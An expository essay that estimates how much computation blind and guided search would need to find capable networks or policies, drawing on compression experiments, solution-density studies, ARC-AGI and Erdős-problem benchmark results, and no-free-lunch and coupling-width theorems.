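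To fill the brain's 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits through learning alone by the age of 20, a person would have to retain about 750,000 bits every second, asleep or awake. If people retain less than that, some of the detail in an adult brain comes from development or chance, and a substitute would not have to copy the details that arose by chance.

The right measure depends on what the searcher is looking for. A searcher who wants a finished adult mind has to find everything it has learned, while one who wants a system that can learn needs to find only something like the genome's contribution, but then has to raise each candidate before testing it. At Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, raising a candidate for 20 years takes about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which reduces the number of bits that a budget can search by 79.

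### Squeezing networks through a small genome

Shuvaev and colleagues built artificial networks with a genomic bottleneck to test how much they could be compressed and still work. A large network, called the p-network (for phenotype), performed a task, and a much smaller g-network (for genome) generated its weights. Each neuron in the p-network had a binary label. Given the labels of two neurons, the g-network produced the strength of the connection between them. Repeating this for every pair generated all of the p-network's weights.

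They first trained the large network briefly on the task, then trained the small one to reproduce the resulting weights. This imperfect copy became the large network's new starting point. They repeated the cycle 500 times on handwritten digit recognition, then measured how well the large network performed with the weights the small one had generated, before any further training.

The digit network had 636,010 parameters and reached 98% accuracy with ordinary training. A g-network of 1,973 parameters, 322 times smaller, generated a version with an initial accuracy of 94%. A g-network with only 613 parameters produced one with 79%, compared with 10% for guessing. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights, accuracy fell to the level of guessing, so the g-network had captured how the weights were arranged as well as their typical sizes. A harder task, sorting colour photographs into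 ten categories, allowed less compression. With a g-network 92 times smaller than the full network, initial accuracy was 76%, compared with 89% for the fully trained network.

Policies for playing video games compressed even better. In the shooting game BeamRider, initial performance stayed excellent up to about 3,500-fold compression. In another test, a simulated cheetah had to run forwards as fast as possible. When controlled by networks trained in the ordinary way, the cheetah often tumbled on its head or slid along on its back, but with compressed networks it ran normally. The compressed networks also adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by 50%, which suggests that compression had discarded tricks that worked only in the original conditions.

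Compression did not help in every case. Starting from the compressed digit network slightly slowed learning on a similar task with pictures of clothes. The photograph networks started from a higher level but improved no faster than others at the same level.

The experiments show that networks with good innate performance can have short descriptions, though the compression is far less than the five or six orders of magnitude that Shuvaev and colleagues calculate for the human cortex. The experiments don't show that a blind search could find those descriptions. Even if each of the 613 parameters in the smallest digit genome could take only two values, there would be 2⁶¹³ combinations, more than the universe's budget allows. Shuvaev and colleagues found the descriptions with gradient descent, the standard training method, which calculates which way to shift each parameter. They also fed what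 the large network had learned back into its genome, which they acknowledge is biologically unrealistic.

### Why density matters more than size

Comparing 2⁶¹³ combinations with a budget would settle the matter if exactly one of them worked. When many work, the cost of a blind search depends on the solution density instead. If the density is p, each random draw succeeds with probability p, the first success comes on draw k with probability (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ × p, and the average of k is

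expected number of draws = 1/p

This formula does not include the size of the candidates, so a billion-parameter network could be easy to find by random search if good networks of that size were common.

A simple artificial neuron multiplies each of two inputs by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. To output 1 for the input (1, 0) and 0 for (0, 1), it needs a positive first weight and a negative second weight. If we draw both weights at random from a range centred on zero, a quarter of all pairs will work, so finding one takes four tries on average. With 16 bits per weight, there are over four billion possible pairs, but about a billion of them are solutions.

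If we now add a billion more weights that connect to nothing, the network's description grows to 16 billion bits, more than twice the length of the human genome, but the search still takes four draws. If we instead keep the two weights and also require a yes to the input (1, 1), the first weight has to outweigh the second. Half the earlier solutions meet this condition, so the search takes eight draws. In this example, adding a requirement to the task makes the search harder, but merely enlarging the network does not.

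Real networks have redundancy too. The digit network of Shuvaev and colleagues has 800 neurons in its middle layer, and swapping any two of them along with their connections leaves the network's answers unchanged. Each solution therefore has about 2⁶⁵⁶⁷ equivalent copies. At 16 bits per parameter, the network takes about ten million bits to write down, so reordering neurons removes less than a thousandth of them. Researchers have to measure whether other kinds of redundancy remove the rest.

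### Drawing networks at random

The most direct way to measure density is to draw networks at random and count how many work, which researchers call "guess and check". *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) describes the method as needing only a probability distribution from which to draw the weights and a threshold for acceptable error on the training examples.

Chiang and colleagues drew attention to guess and check with *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2022). Scherlis and Belrose report that on the very simple tasks in that study, networks found this way did about as well on examples outside their training set as networks trained by gradient descent. This surprised anyone who thought that gradient descent itself made networks generalise in this way.

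*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) uses guess and check to estimate the probability that a random network fits every training example. For comparison, a function that gives random yes-or-no answers fits n examples with probability 1/2ⁿ. Fitting 40 examples this way would be as hard as opening the lock with 40 switches, and fitting 400 would exhaust the universe's budget. If guess and check is more practical than this for networks, something about the networks must be the reason.

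Networks with random weights usually compute simple functions, according to *Neural Redshift* (2024). This bias is useful because simple functions that fit the training examples tend to work on new ones too. The same study could not reproduce the result of Chiang and colleagues using a network design that lacked this bias. But the bias also leads some random networks to give nearly the same answer to every input, which makes them worse than random functions at fitting a small set of mixed examples.

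Density also affects how much data guess and check needs, but far less than it affects the number of draws. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) shows that the number of training examples needed depends on −log p, where p is now the probability that a random network matches the right answers everywhere. Suppose p is one in a million. A network that is wrong on 10% of inputs passes each new example with probability 0.9, so its chance of passing 132 in a row is below one in a million. With somewhat more examples than that, most networks that pass are right or nearly right. If the right networks were a million times rarer, guess and check would need only twice as many examples but a million times as many draws. Guess and check can therefore be infeasible even for a task that needs a modest amount of data.

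Much of this research concerns the volume hypothesis, the idea that training finds networks that generalise because such networks take up more of the space of possible weights than networks that merely fit the training data. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) trained between 10,000 and a million networks at a time and counted how often each function appeared. Scherlis and Belrose consider this evidence that training finds functions roughly in proportion to how common they are among random networks that fit the data.

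Later experiments seemed to contradict each other. In some, random networks that fitted the training data perfectly did poorly on new examples. Others, which estimated densities with a different method, supported the volume hypothesis. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) noticed in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* that the two groups of experiments had used training sets of different sizes, and they examined the sizes in between.

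Researchers used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which steers a random walk away from levels of accuracy it has already visited often. This lets the walk reach networks too rare to draw at random, and the amount of steering shows how rare they are. Across several binary network designs, networks trained with gradients generalised better than randomly sampled ones, but their advantage usually shrank as the training set grew.

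This result concerns only networks that already fit the training data, and what share of them also do well on new examples. Networks that generalise could be the large majority of those that fit and still be far too rare among all possible networks to find by drawing at random. The result is therefore little help in estimating how many networks a blind search would have to try.

### The odds of drawing a trained language model

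Scherlis and Belrose estimated such odds for Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They estimated the probability that weights drawn from the distribution used to start its training would already behave like the trained model, meaning that their predictions would differ from the trained model's by less than 0.01 nats (about 0.014 bits) on average. The estimate is one in 10 to the power of 360 million, or about 2 to the power of minus 1.2 billion.

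Scherlis and Belrose estimated the volume of the region in weight space where a trained model behaves the same. No one could measure this volume by drawing random networks, so they started from the trained model and worked outwards. They picked a random direction, moved along it until the predictions had changed too much, and recorded the distance. They then estimated the volume from the distances in many directions. In millions of dimensions, a few unusually long directions account for nearly all the volume, and random picks almost always miss them. Scherlis and Belrose reduced this problem by favouring directions in which the model's behaviour was likely to change slowly. Their method almost never overestimates the volume, but they say it is still unclear how far their results fall below the true value.

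The estimate seems to depend heavily on how the weights are drawn. At 32 bits each, the model's 31 million parameters fill a file just under a billion bits long. A file of random bits that long would therefore have a better chance of matching the model exactly than the estimate gives for landing near it. The estimate may be far too low, or the starting distribution may make some of the trained weights extremely unlikely.

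The region also surrounds only one trained model. Many other networks must predict text equally well while differing from this one by more than 0.01 nats, and finding any of them would count as success. The estimate therefore doesn't give the density of all good language models, which would require knowing the number and size of all such regions. Still, to bring the search within the universe's budget, all the other good networks together would have to occupy about 10 to the power of 360 million times as much volume as this region. Reordering the model's neurons produces other networks that work equally well, but they add far less volume than that.

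Dividing 1.2 billion bits by Pythia 31M's 31 million parameters gives about 39 bits per parameter, but that rate can't safely be applied to a model with a trillion parameters. The two-weight neuron shows that adding parameters need not make solutions rarer. Scherlis and Belrose found that the region around Pythia 31M shrank during training, which they interpret as the model becoming more complex as it learned. A model that can do much more is therefore probably even harder to hit at random, at least among networks of the same design, though how much harder is difficult to estimate.

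Neither the estimate nor any extrapolation from it measures how much compute it takes to find a model by training. An ordinary training run produced Pythia 31M, even though a random draw would have had only a minute chance of producing it.

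## How hard a realistic environment is to solve by search

The goal of most searches is to find a policy that does well in some environment, rather than to reproduce a particular network. The size of the environment poorly predicts how hard such a policy is to find.

### Complex worlds and complex policies

A maze on a grid with a million possible wall positions can take a million bits to describe. But if the entrance and exit are both in the outer wall, an agent can get through by keeping its right hand on the wall, and the same few instructions work in a maze a thousand times larger. Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, gives this rule as the kind of policy that would be shortest for mazes in general.

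Go, by contrast, has rules that fit on a page, but people have studied for centuries how to play it well, and AlphaGo Zero needed millions of games to learn. In principle, a short program can play Go perfectly by trying every possible continuation to the end of the game before each move. Any finite game with simple rules has a short perfect policy of this kind, because the program needs only the rules and an exhaustive search, but it may be far too slow to use. Any useful measure of difficulty therefore has to count running time as well as program length.

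Difficulty also has to be measured from the policy rather than the task's description. Hernández-Orallo points out that tasks with very similar descriptions can need very different policies, and that a single policy can solve tasks with very different descriptions.

### Difficulty as the work of finding a policy

Hernández-Orallo defines the difficulty of a task as the base-2 logarithm of the number of computational steps it takes to find an acceptable policy and verify that it is acceptable. He uses Levin search as the model searcher, which gives

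difficulty = smallest value of l + log₂ s + log₂ b

where l is the length of a policy in bits, s is the number of steps it takes per trial, b is the number of trials needed to verify it, and the minimum is over all acceptable policies. Without the last term, this is the Levin complexity, Kt, with a policy in place of an object.

Scores range from 0 to 1, and a policy is acceptable if its average score is at least 1 − ε, where ε is the tolerance level. Hernández-Orallo illustrates this with a task that researchers have given to dolphins, sea lions and many other animals. The animal sees two panels with different numbers of dots and has to choose one by quantity. A bottlenose dolphin called Talon, for example, got a reward for choosing the panel with fewer dots.

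A program could solve this task by counting the dots, but Hernández-Orallo tried programs that instead pick random points on each panel, check how many land on a dot, and choose the panel with fewer hits. Such a program is right 87% of the time with 100 points per panel, 85% with 50, 75% with ten, and 57.5% with one, which is still better than guessing.

How hard the task is depends on the score required to pass. Many animal studies treat 80% as success, which a program can reach by sampling 50 points but not ten. If 70% were enough, ten points would do. A 99% threshold would require much heavier sampling or a program that counts.

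*Universal Psychometrics Tasks* gives no difficulties for real-world jobs, because calculating a job's difficulty requires knowing the best policy for it. But we can compare its difficulty scale with the search budgets in the earlier table. *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (2014) suggests that a maximum difficulty of 200 would be more than enough for a test, since searching a space of 200-bit policies without prior knowledge is "really challenging". Cotra's estimate of the computation done by all of evolution is enough to search only a 136-bit space, even if each candidate takes just one operation.

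### Why chance multiplies the trials

In the maze, a single run shows whether a policy works. In most realistic environments luck affects the score, so a good policy sometimes fails and a bad one sometimes succeeds. The searcher has to repeat the trial until the average is reliable. Hernández-Orallo estimates the number of trials as

b = z²σ² / m²

Here σ² is the variance of the score, m is the margin between the policy's average score and the threshold, and z depends on how confident the searcher wants to be. For 95% confidence, z is 1.96.

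Suppose a policy succeeds half the time and the threshold is 45%. The variance is 0.25 and the margin is 0.05, so verification takes about 384 trials. (Hernández-Orallo's table lists 97 for this case, a quarter of what his formula gives, but a factor of four changes the difficulty by only two bits.) If the threshold were 49%, verification would take about 9,600 trials. A policy exactly at the threshold can never be verified.

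The formula assumes that every candidate takes as many trials to test as the right one. In practice, a searcher can reject a very poor candidate after a few trials but needs more to reject one that almost succeeds. Hernández-Orallo describes a task with a threshold of 0.5 in which every wrong policy scores 0.499999. Ruling those out would take far more trials than confirming a policy that scores 0.55.

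A large search is also more likely to accept a poor candidate by luck. Testing at 95% confidence may be enough for one candidate, but a search through a million poor candidates could accept many of them. Hernández-Orallo's remedy is to run extra trials, such as 30 more, on each candidate that passes before stopping the search. A stricter searcher could reduce the chance of error on each candidate to one in a million from the start. By the same formula, this takes only about six times as many trials as 95% confidence, so guarding against luck makes a search longer but not hopeless.

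### When learning is the shorter policy

A policy doesn't have to contain the solution if the agent can learn it from the environment. In one of Hernández-Orallo's tasks, the agent has to output a long text that never changes, and it sees the correct text after each trial. An agent without memory needs the whole text in its program, at least in compressed form. An incompressible text of 1,000 characters takes 7,000 bits, which is far beyond any physical budget for blind search. An agent with memory can use the policy "repeat the text from the previous trial", which is only a few instructions long and fails only on the first trial.

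Writing out a very short text takes fewer instructions than copying it. Learning from examples is therefore the better policy only when the thing to be learned is longer than the instructions for learning it. That is likely in realistic environments, where an agent may have to know the layout of a city or the vocabulary of a language. The environment supplies this information through trials, so the search doesn't have to find it by guessing.

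The policy "try every program and keep the best one" creates a difficulty for the definition because it has the same length whatever the task. If an agent had unlimited trials, the time it spent learning would not affect its average score, and no solvable task would require a longer policy than this one. Hernández-Orallo first considers averaging over a fixed, limited number of trials, so that slow learners score badly. His final formula derives the number of trials from how long verification takes.

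### What a search in an environment costs

Hernández-Orallo counts only the agent's steps. An agent that waits for a signal uses no computation while it sleeps, and whatever computation the environment needs is left out. Anyone who runs the search in a simulation has to provide both, so the search budget needed is

C = N × b × T × (R + W)

where N is the number of candidates, b the number of trials for each, and T the length of a trial in seconds. As before, R and W are the FLOP/s needed to run the agent and its world. In a blind search, N is about one divided by the solution density.

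Suppose we search for a program that controls a delivery robot in a simulated town, and one program in 2⁴⁰ is good enough. The search then needs about 1.1 trillion candidates, each tested in 384 trials of ten minutes. Running the program takes 10⁹ FLOP/s, and simulating the town takes 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, which is Sempere's figure for Minecraft. Each trial therefore takes about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, and the whole search takes 1.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or about 250 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

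With these numbers, the computation per trial is the largest factor, and nearly all of it goes into simulating the town. But the number of candidates is the factor that can grow fastest, as becomes clear when one changes a single assumption at a time:

| Change to the example | Multiplies the total by |
|---|---|
| A good policy needs 60 right bits instead of 40 | 1,000,000 |
| The agent needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's figure for a brain | 2,000 |
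| A trial lasts a day instead of ten minutes | 144 |
| The margin is one percentage point instead of five | 25 |
| The agent needs 10¹¹ FLOP/s instead of 10⁹ | 1.2 |

A brain-sized agent, day-long trials and a narrow margin would together multiply the computation needed for the search by about seven million. Making the policy 23 bits longer would have about the same effect. A more detailed world could also add many orders of magnitude, especially if the search had to recreate the conditions in which animals evolved. Still, reducing the computation per test cuts the total only by a fixed factor, while information about where to look can remove bits from the exponent.

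### Searching for programs on ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle benchmarks designed by François Chollet. Researchers have tried both kinds of search on it, testing enormous numbers of candidates and choosing a few well. In its original form, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People find this easy. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people scored 97% and 98% on the hidden tasks of the first version, ARC-AGI-1.

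These puzzles are about as convenient for search as an environment can be. Each candidate is a program that transforms grids, and the search can test it immediately on the example pairs. The result doesn't depend on chance, so one trial is enough, and there is no world to simulate. The compute needed depends on the number of candidates and the time it takes to run each one.

In 2020, Johan Sokrates Wind won the first ARC contest on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, with a search of this kind. He wrote a large collection of grid operations by hand, such as cropping, recolouring and mirroring, and his program searched for combinations of them that fitted the examples. It solved about 20% of the hidden tasks. With 100 operations there are 100 million chains of four, or about 27 bits, which a computer can search easily. But the program can't solve a task whose rule needs an operation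 missing from the collection, or a much longer chain.

In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt used a language model, GPT-4o, to propose the candidates instead. It wrote about 8,000 Python programs for each task, including corrected versions of earlier attempts, and he selected those that reproduced the examples. This solved about half of a public set of tasks. A blind search with 8,000 candidates could not cover every two-character text. GPT-4o's training had narrowed the search to programs that looked like plausible solutions, so choosing one of them took only about 13 bits of information.

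Later systems also learned from the search itself. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmarks, describes one called SOAR in its summary of the 2025 contest. SOAR retrains a language model on its own attempts at writing programs, and it solved up to 52% of ARC-AGI-1 without hand-written operations. Another entry, CompressARC, used no pretraining. It trained a small network on each puzzle separately to find a short description of that puzzle, and solved between 20% and 34% of ARC-AGI-1 but only about 4% of the harder ARC-AGI-2.

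ARC-AGI-2 keeps the grids but has rules that are harder for machines to find. At least two members of the public solved each of its tasks without training. The best of 1,455 teams in the 2025 contest scored 24%, and *ARC Prize 2025* puts the cost at 20 cents per task. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% in the 2026 contest and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* gives the limit for contest entries as $50 of computation for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each. If that limit applied in 2026, the score nearly quadrupled in a year while the allowance per task stayed well under a dollar. Cheaper computing cannot explain much of that gain, so most of it must have come from better use of the budget.

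### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) replaced the grids with turn-based games that come without instructions. The agent has to discover what its actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Its score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people, so the benchmark limits trials as well as computation. The Decoder reported that the designers also planned to stop agents after five times as many attempts as people had needed.

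A limit of a few hundred moves rules out blind search. If a level takes 30 moves and each move is a choice among five, there are about 10²¹ possible sequences. An agent can try almost none of them within the limit, so it has to work out the rules from what it sees.

When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, every frontier model scored below 1%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, which is the software that passes observations to a model and determines what it can remember. Both figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize ran both at several levels of reasoning effort:

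| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

Each cost covers a whole run over the hidden games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per attempted game, before bonuses, so Astra's best run cost as much as nearly 1,500 human attempts. Searching with people was still much cheaper, though most of their pay was for their time.

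In this table, the more expensive runs mostly did worse. Memory mattered more than spending, as it does for the agent that copies a long text from the previous trial. A model that doesn't retain its earlier reasoning has to work out the same rule again. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With retained reasoning and condensed conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had passed the first.

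Comparing scores from different harnesses doesn't measure progress between models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises a widely shared comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still eight times Sol's score.

A harness can also contain information about the task. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6, which scored under 1% on the official test, reached 97.1% on a known game with software built by hand for the purpose. The people who built that software had done part of the search. This applies less to the Provider Adapter, because its memory features are not specific to the games.

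Astra also needed few trials. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. ARC Prize had expected people to need fewer actions than machines even after machines began to solve the games. Astra's notes suggest how it managed this. They record each game's objects and rules in its own compact notation. When a different harness let it run code, it wrote simulators and search programs for individual games, including one for finding routes through a maze, and checked their predictions against what happened. Much of the search then took place inside its own model of the game, where a wrong move didn't use up any actions.

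The latest results continue the trend. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the Provider Adapter, and that Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%.

### Sixty-eight open problems at $300 each

The designers of a puzzle know that it has a solution of reasonable size. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tested AI models on problems where nobody knew whether such a solution existed. Bloom runs a website that catalogues the many hundreds of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. From the 652 still open, he chose 68 conjectures for their interest and apparent difficulty. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It had one attempt at each, limited to $300 and 72 hours.

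GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models tested solved none. Astra disproved problem 74, about colouring infinite networks, for $218 in 15 hours. It proved problem 126, about the prime factors of sums, for $247 in 16 hours.

The run also accidentally tested a larger budget. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom used the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Attempts that reached the limit had actually cost between $545 and $572. After recalculating the costs, they excluded a disproof of problem 1 because it had cost $405. Nearly doubling the budget therefore raised the number of solutions from two to three.

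Problem 1 is probably the oldest of Erdős's open problems, dating from 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. The first n powers of two, starting from 1, form such a set, and the largest of them is half of 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in any such set of n numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that, for any fraction, there is a set whose largest number is less than that fraction of 2ⁿ.

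Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts Astra solved five problems, for a total of more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. That is eleven times as much money for two and a half times as many solutions. The attempts varied too much to give a reliable curve, but they do show large differences between problems:

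| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All 172 attempts on another 56 problems failed. If the average success rate had been even 1.7%, the chance of at least one solution would have been 95%. Adamczewski and Bloom conclude that spending more produces more solutions, and it did for problems such as 548 and 571. For most of the others, repeating the attempt looks like a poor use of money.

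Those failures don't show that the problems were out of reach. Epoch AI's results page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 of the 68 as solved by people or AI systems by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. So at least a few of the 172 failed attempts must have been on problems that another search solved within about two months.

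The amount of computation behind those solutions is harder to establish. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) criticizes AI companies for disclosing little about the experiments behind their most impressive results. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who makes the related point that companies announce their successes but not their failures. Without information about the failed attempts and the computation they used, nobody can tell whether the 17 solutions required a better searcher or just a much larger budget.

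### Long trials, costly trials and missing checkers

ARC-AGI and the Erdős problems show that a search with a modest budget can solve unfamiliar and difficult tasks when a trained model chooses the candidates. But in both cases, almost every other term in the formula for the search budget is small. ARC Prize acknowledges that its games are closed-ended and deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Its human testers took about ten minutes per game. A Lean proof needs no environment, and once the computer has accepted it, it doesn't need to be checked again.

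The search for a robot controller required about 4 × 10¹⁴ simulated trials of ten minutes each. With a real robot in a real town, those trials would take eight billion years, or 8,000 years with a million robots working in parallel, and would cause many collisions. More computation doesn't shorten a physical trial. It helps only if the searcher has a simulation accurate enough that a policy that works in it also works in the real world, and establishing that takes real trials too.

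Long tasks also limit how often a searcher can learn from its results. It may take 20 years to find out whether a policy for managing a forest works. A searcher with enough forests could test hundreds of policies at the same time, but could use the results to choose better ones only five times in a century. Feedback during the trial would help if early signs, such as the growth of young trees, predicted the outcome.

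Some tasks lack any reliable test of success. Adamczewski and Bloom note that even in mathematics, most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, and a computer cannot check the proof unless someone writes it in a formal language. That can take a lot of work. Epoch AI cites an OpenAI model's 18-page proof of a result on distances between points. The formal version, in Lean, took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it also had to include a proof of an earlier result that the 18-page version could cite.

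The alternative is to have people judge the candidates. In the second round of First Proof, a project that tests AI on unpublished research problems, 30 expert referees judged 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. Expert review worked for 39 submissions, but it would not work for the 8,000 programs that Greenblatt sampled for a single puzzle.

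An automatic checker that is only roughly right fails in a different way, by passing too many bad candidates. Suppose one candidate in a trillion is good, and the checker wrongly passes one bad candidate in a million. A blind search would then turn up about a million bad candidates that pass the check for each good one, and someone would still have to tell them apart.

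## How structure in a problem reduces the search

A search guided by information about where to look can find solutions far beyond the reach of blind search. That information may come from the problem, if partly right answers score better than wrong ones, or from the searcher's earlier work.

### A lock with partial feedback

Take a lock with 60 switches, each up or down, and divide the switches into blocks of w. After each try, a display shows how many blocks are right, counting from the left and stopping at the first block that contains a mistake. Silva (2026), in *The program is still there*, studies a class of programs that behave like this lock. If every setting is equally likely, he proves, the best strategy for k switches takes on average

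1 + (k/w) × (2ʷ − 1)/2

tries. The searcher keeps the blocks that the display has confirmed and changes the block where the count stopped. Each failed try rules out one arrangement of that block. A block has 2ʷ arrangements, so the searcher goes through (2ʷ − 1)/2 wrong ones on average before reaching the right one. There are k/w blocks to get through, and the try that opens the lock adds one.

| Switches per block | Average tries for 60 switches | Time at a billion tries a second |
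|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 31 nanoseconds |
| 6 | 316 | 316 nanoseconds |
| 20 | 1.6 million | 1.6 milliseconds |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 1.1 seconds |
| 60 | 5.8 × 10¹⁷ | 18 years |

With one block of 60, the display shows nothing until the lock opens, so the search is blind. With blocks of one, a person making one try a second opens the lock in about half a minute. A machine would have to make almost 2 × 10¹⁶ tries a second to open the blind version as quickly.

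Feedback reduces the number of tries a search needs, while faster hardware only shortens each try. Picking out one setting among 2⁶⁰ takes 60 bits of information, all of which must come from the display. With single-switch blocks, each reading supplies about 1.9 bits on average. The blind lock gives the same reading after almost every try, so each reading supplies only about 10⁻¹⁶ bits on average.

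Feedback also slows the growth of the search as switches are added. Each extra switch adds half a try on average if the lock gives feedback on every switch separately, but doubles the work if it gives none. A lock with 10,000 switches and separate feedback on each opens after about 5,001 tries, even though it has far too many settings to list with a universe-sized search budget.

A single large block can still make up most of the search. If 40 of the 60 switches are each their own block and the other 20 form one block, the search takes about 524,000 tries on average, and the 40 single-switch blocks account for only 20 of them.

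### What the no free lunch theorems show

The table may seem to contradict the no free lunch theorem, which Chollet used in his argument against an intelligence explosion. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) states the original version, which concerns search methods that learn about a problem only by testing candidates. Any two such methods that don't use randomness and never test the same candidate twice perform equally well, by any measure of performance, when averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to the candidates.

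Suppose there are three candidates, A, B and C, and each either passes or fails, which makes eight possible problems. If A passes, four problems remain, and B passes in two of them and fails in the other two. The same holds for C. The result for A therefore doesn't help in choosing what to test next, and no rule for choosing can beat any other on average across the eight problems.

Igel and Toussaint describe a sharper version of this result in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. All methods have the same average performance over a finite set of problems if and only if the problems are equally likely and the set is closed under permutation. A set is closed under permutation if shuffling the scores among the candidates in any of its problems always gives a problem that is also in the set.

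Blind locks meet this condition. Shuffling the scores of a lock that opens at one setting gives another lock that opens at one setting, so no order of trying the settings is better than any other. Locks with partial feedback don't meet it, because after a shuffle a setting with 59 correct switches might score zero while its opposite scores 59, which never happens in a lock of this kind. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to them, and a good strategy can need 31 tries while a poor one needs vastly more.

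An average over all possible problems gives almost all its weight to problems that no person could state. With 60 switches and a pass-or-fail score, writing out a single problem takes one bit for each combination of switch positions, or about 144 petabytes. All but a tiny fraction of these lists have no appreciably shorter description, and any problem that a person can state on a page belongs to that tiny fraction. Igel and Toussaint report that very few sets of problems are closed under permutation, and that the classes of problems that matter in practice are unlikely to be.

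This limits what the theorem shows about the world, but it doesn't mean that useful searches are easy. The problem of finding a 500-bit encryption key can be stated briefly, yet solving it may still require trying every key. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) argues that anyone who designs a search method assumes, usually without saying so, that some problems are more likely than others. The method works well to the extent that this assumption fits the problems it is used on.

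### Coupling width and the cost of searching by score

Silva's main result replaces the average over all problems with a bound for searches that learn about a candidate only through its score, as Levin search and evolutionary methods do. He treats a program as a list of choices, such as which operation to perform at each step, and starts from a poor baseline program. A set of choices is coupled if changing only some of them leaves the score unchanged, but some change to all of them at once improves it. The coupling width is the size of the largest coupled set.

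In the lock, the coupling width is the block size, w. (Each switch in Silva's version starts in a third, neutral position, so the searcher has two new positions to choose from.) If each choice has d options and m of the combined changes improve the score, then in the worst case a search by score needs at least a constant multiple of

(d − 1)ʷ / m

tries. To prove this, Silva imagines an opponent who decides where to hide the improving combinations. Until the searcher changes all w choices, every score equals the baseline, so the opponent gives nothing away. Among the combinations that do change them all, the opponent can place the good ones where the searcher will look last.

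The base of the exponential depends on what the searcher is choosing. Silva's programs have eight registers (places to store a number) and 54 options for each operation. Ten coupled register choices give 7¹⁰ combinations, or about 280 million, while ten coupled operation choices give 53¹⁰, or about 1.7 × 10¹⁷.

A searcher can avoid some of this work by describing the problem differently. Suppose someone fits the blind lock with a master switch that sets all 60 switches correctly. Opening the lock now takes one flick, but the person who wired the master switch had to know the 60-bit combination. If the combination were "all up", both the wiring instructions and a description of the answer would be much shorter.

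Silva generalises this into a conservation law. For a search over operations in his programs, it is

bits of built-in structure + log₂(remaining tries) ≥ 0.995 × K − a small term

where K is the Kolmogorov complexity of the sequence that the program has to produce, and the small term grows with the logarithm of the sequence's length. Each bit of structure built into the search can at most halve the number of candidates left to test. If K is 100 bits and the designer builds in 60, the search still needs around 2³⁹·⁵ tries in the worst case, or nearly 800 billion, ignoring the small term. With nothing built in, the bound comes close to the factor of 2ˡ in Levin's upper bound.

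The law holds only under strict conditions. The score must record only whether a candidate reproduces the whole sequence exactly, with no partial credit. Only one program may produce the sequence, and describing that program must take as many bits as picking one candidate from the whole search space. The new description of the problem must be reasonably short, preserve every score and keep a single solution. Silva leaves open whether the law still holds when a new description creates more solutions. Many different programs would presumably count as generally intelligent, so the law can't be applied to the search for one without further argument.

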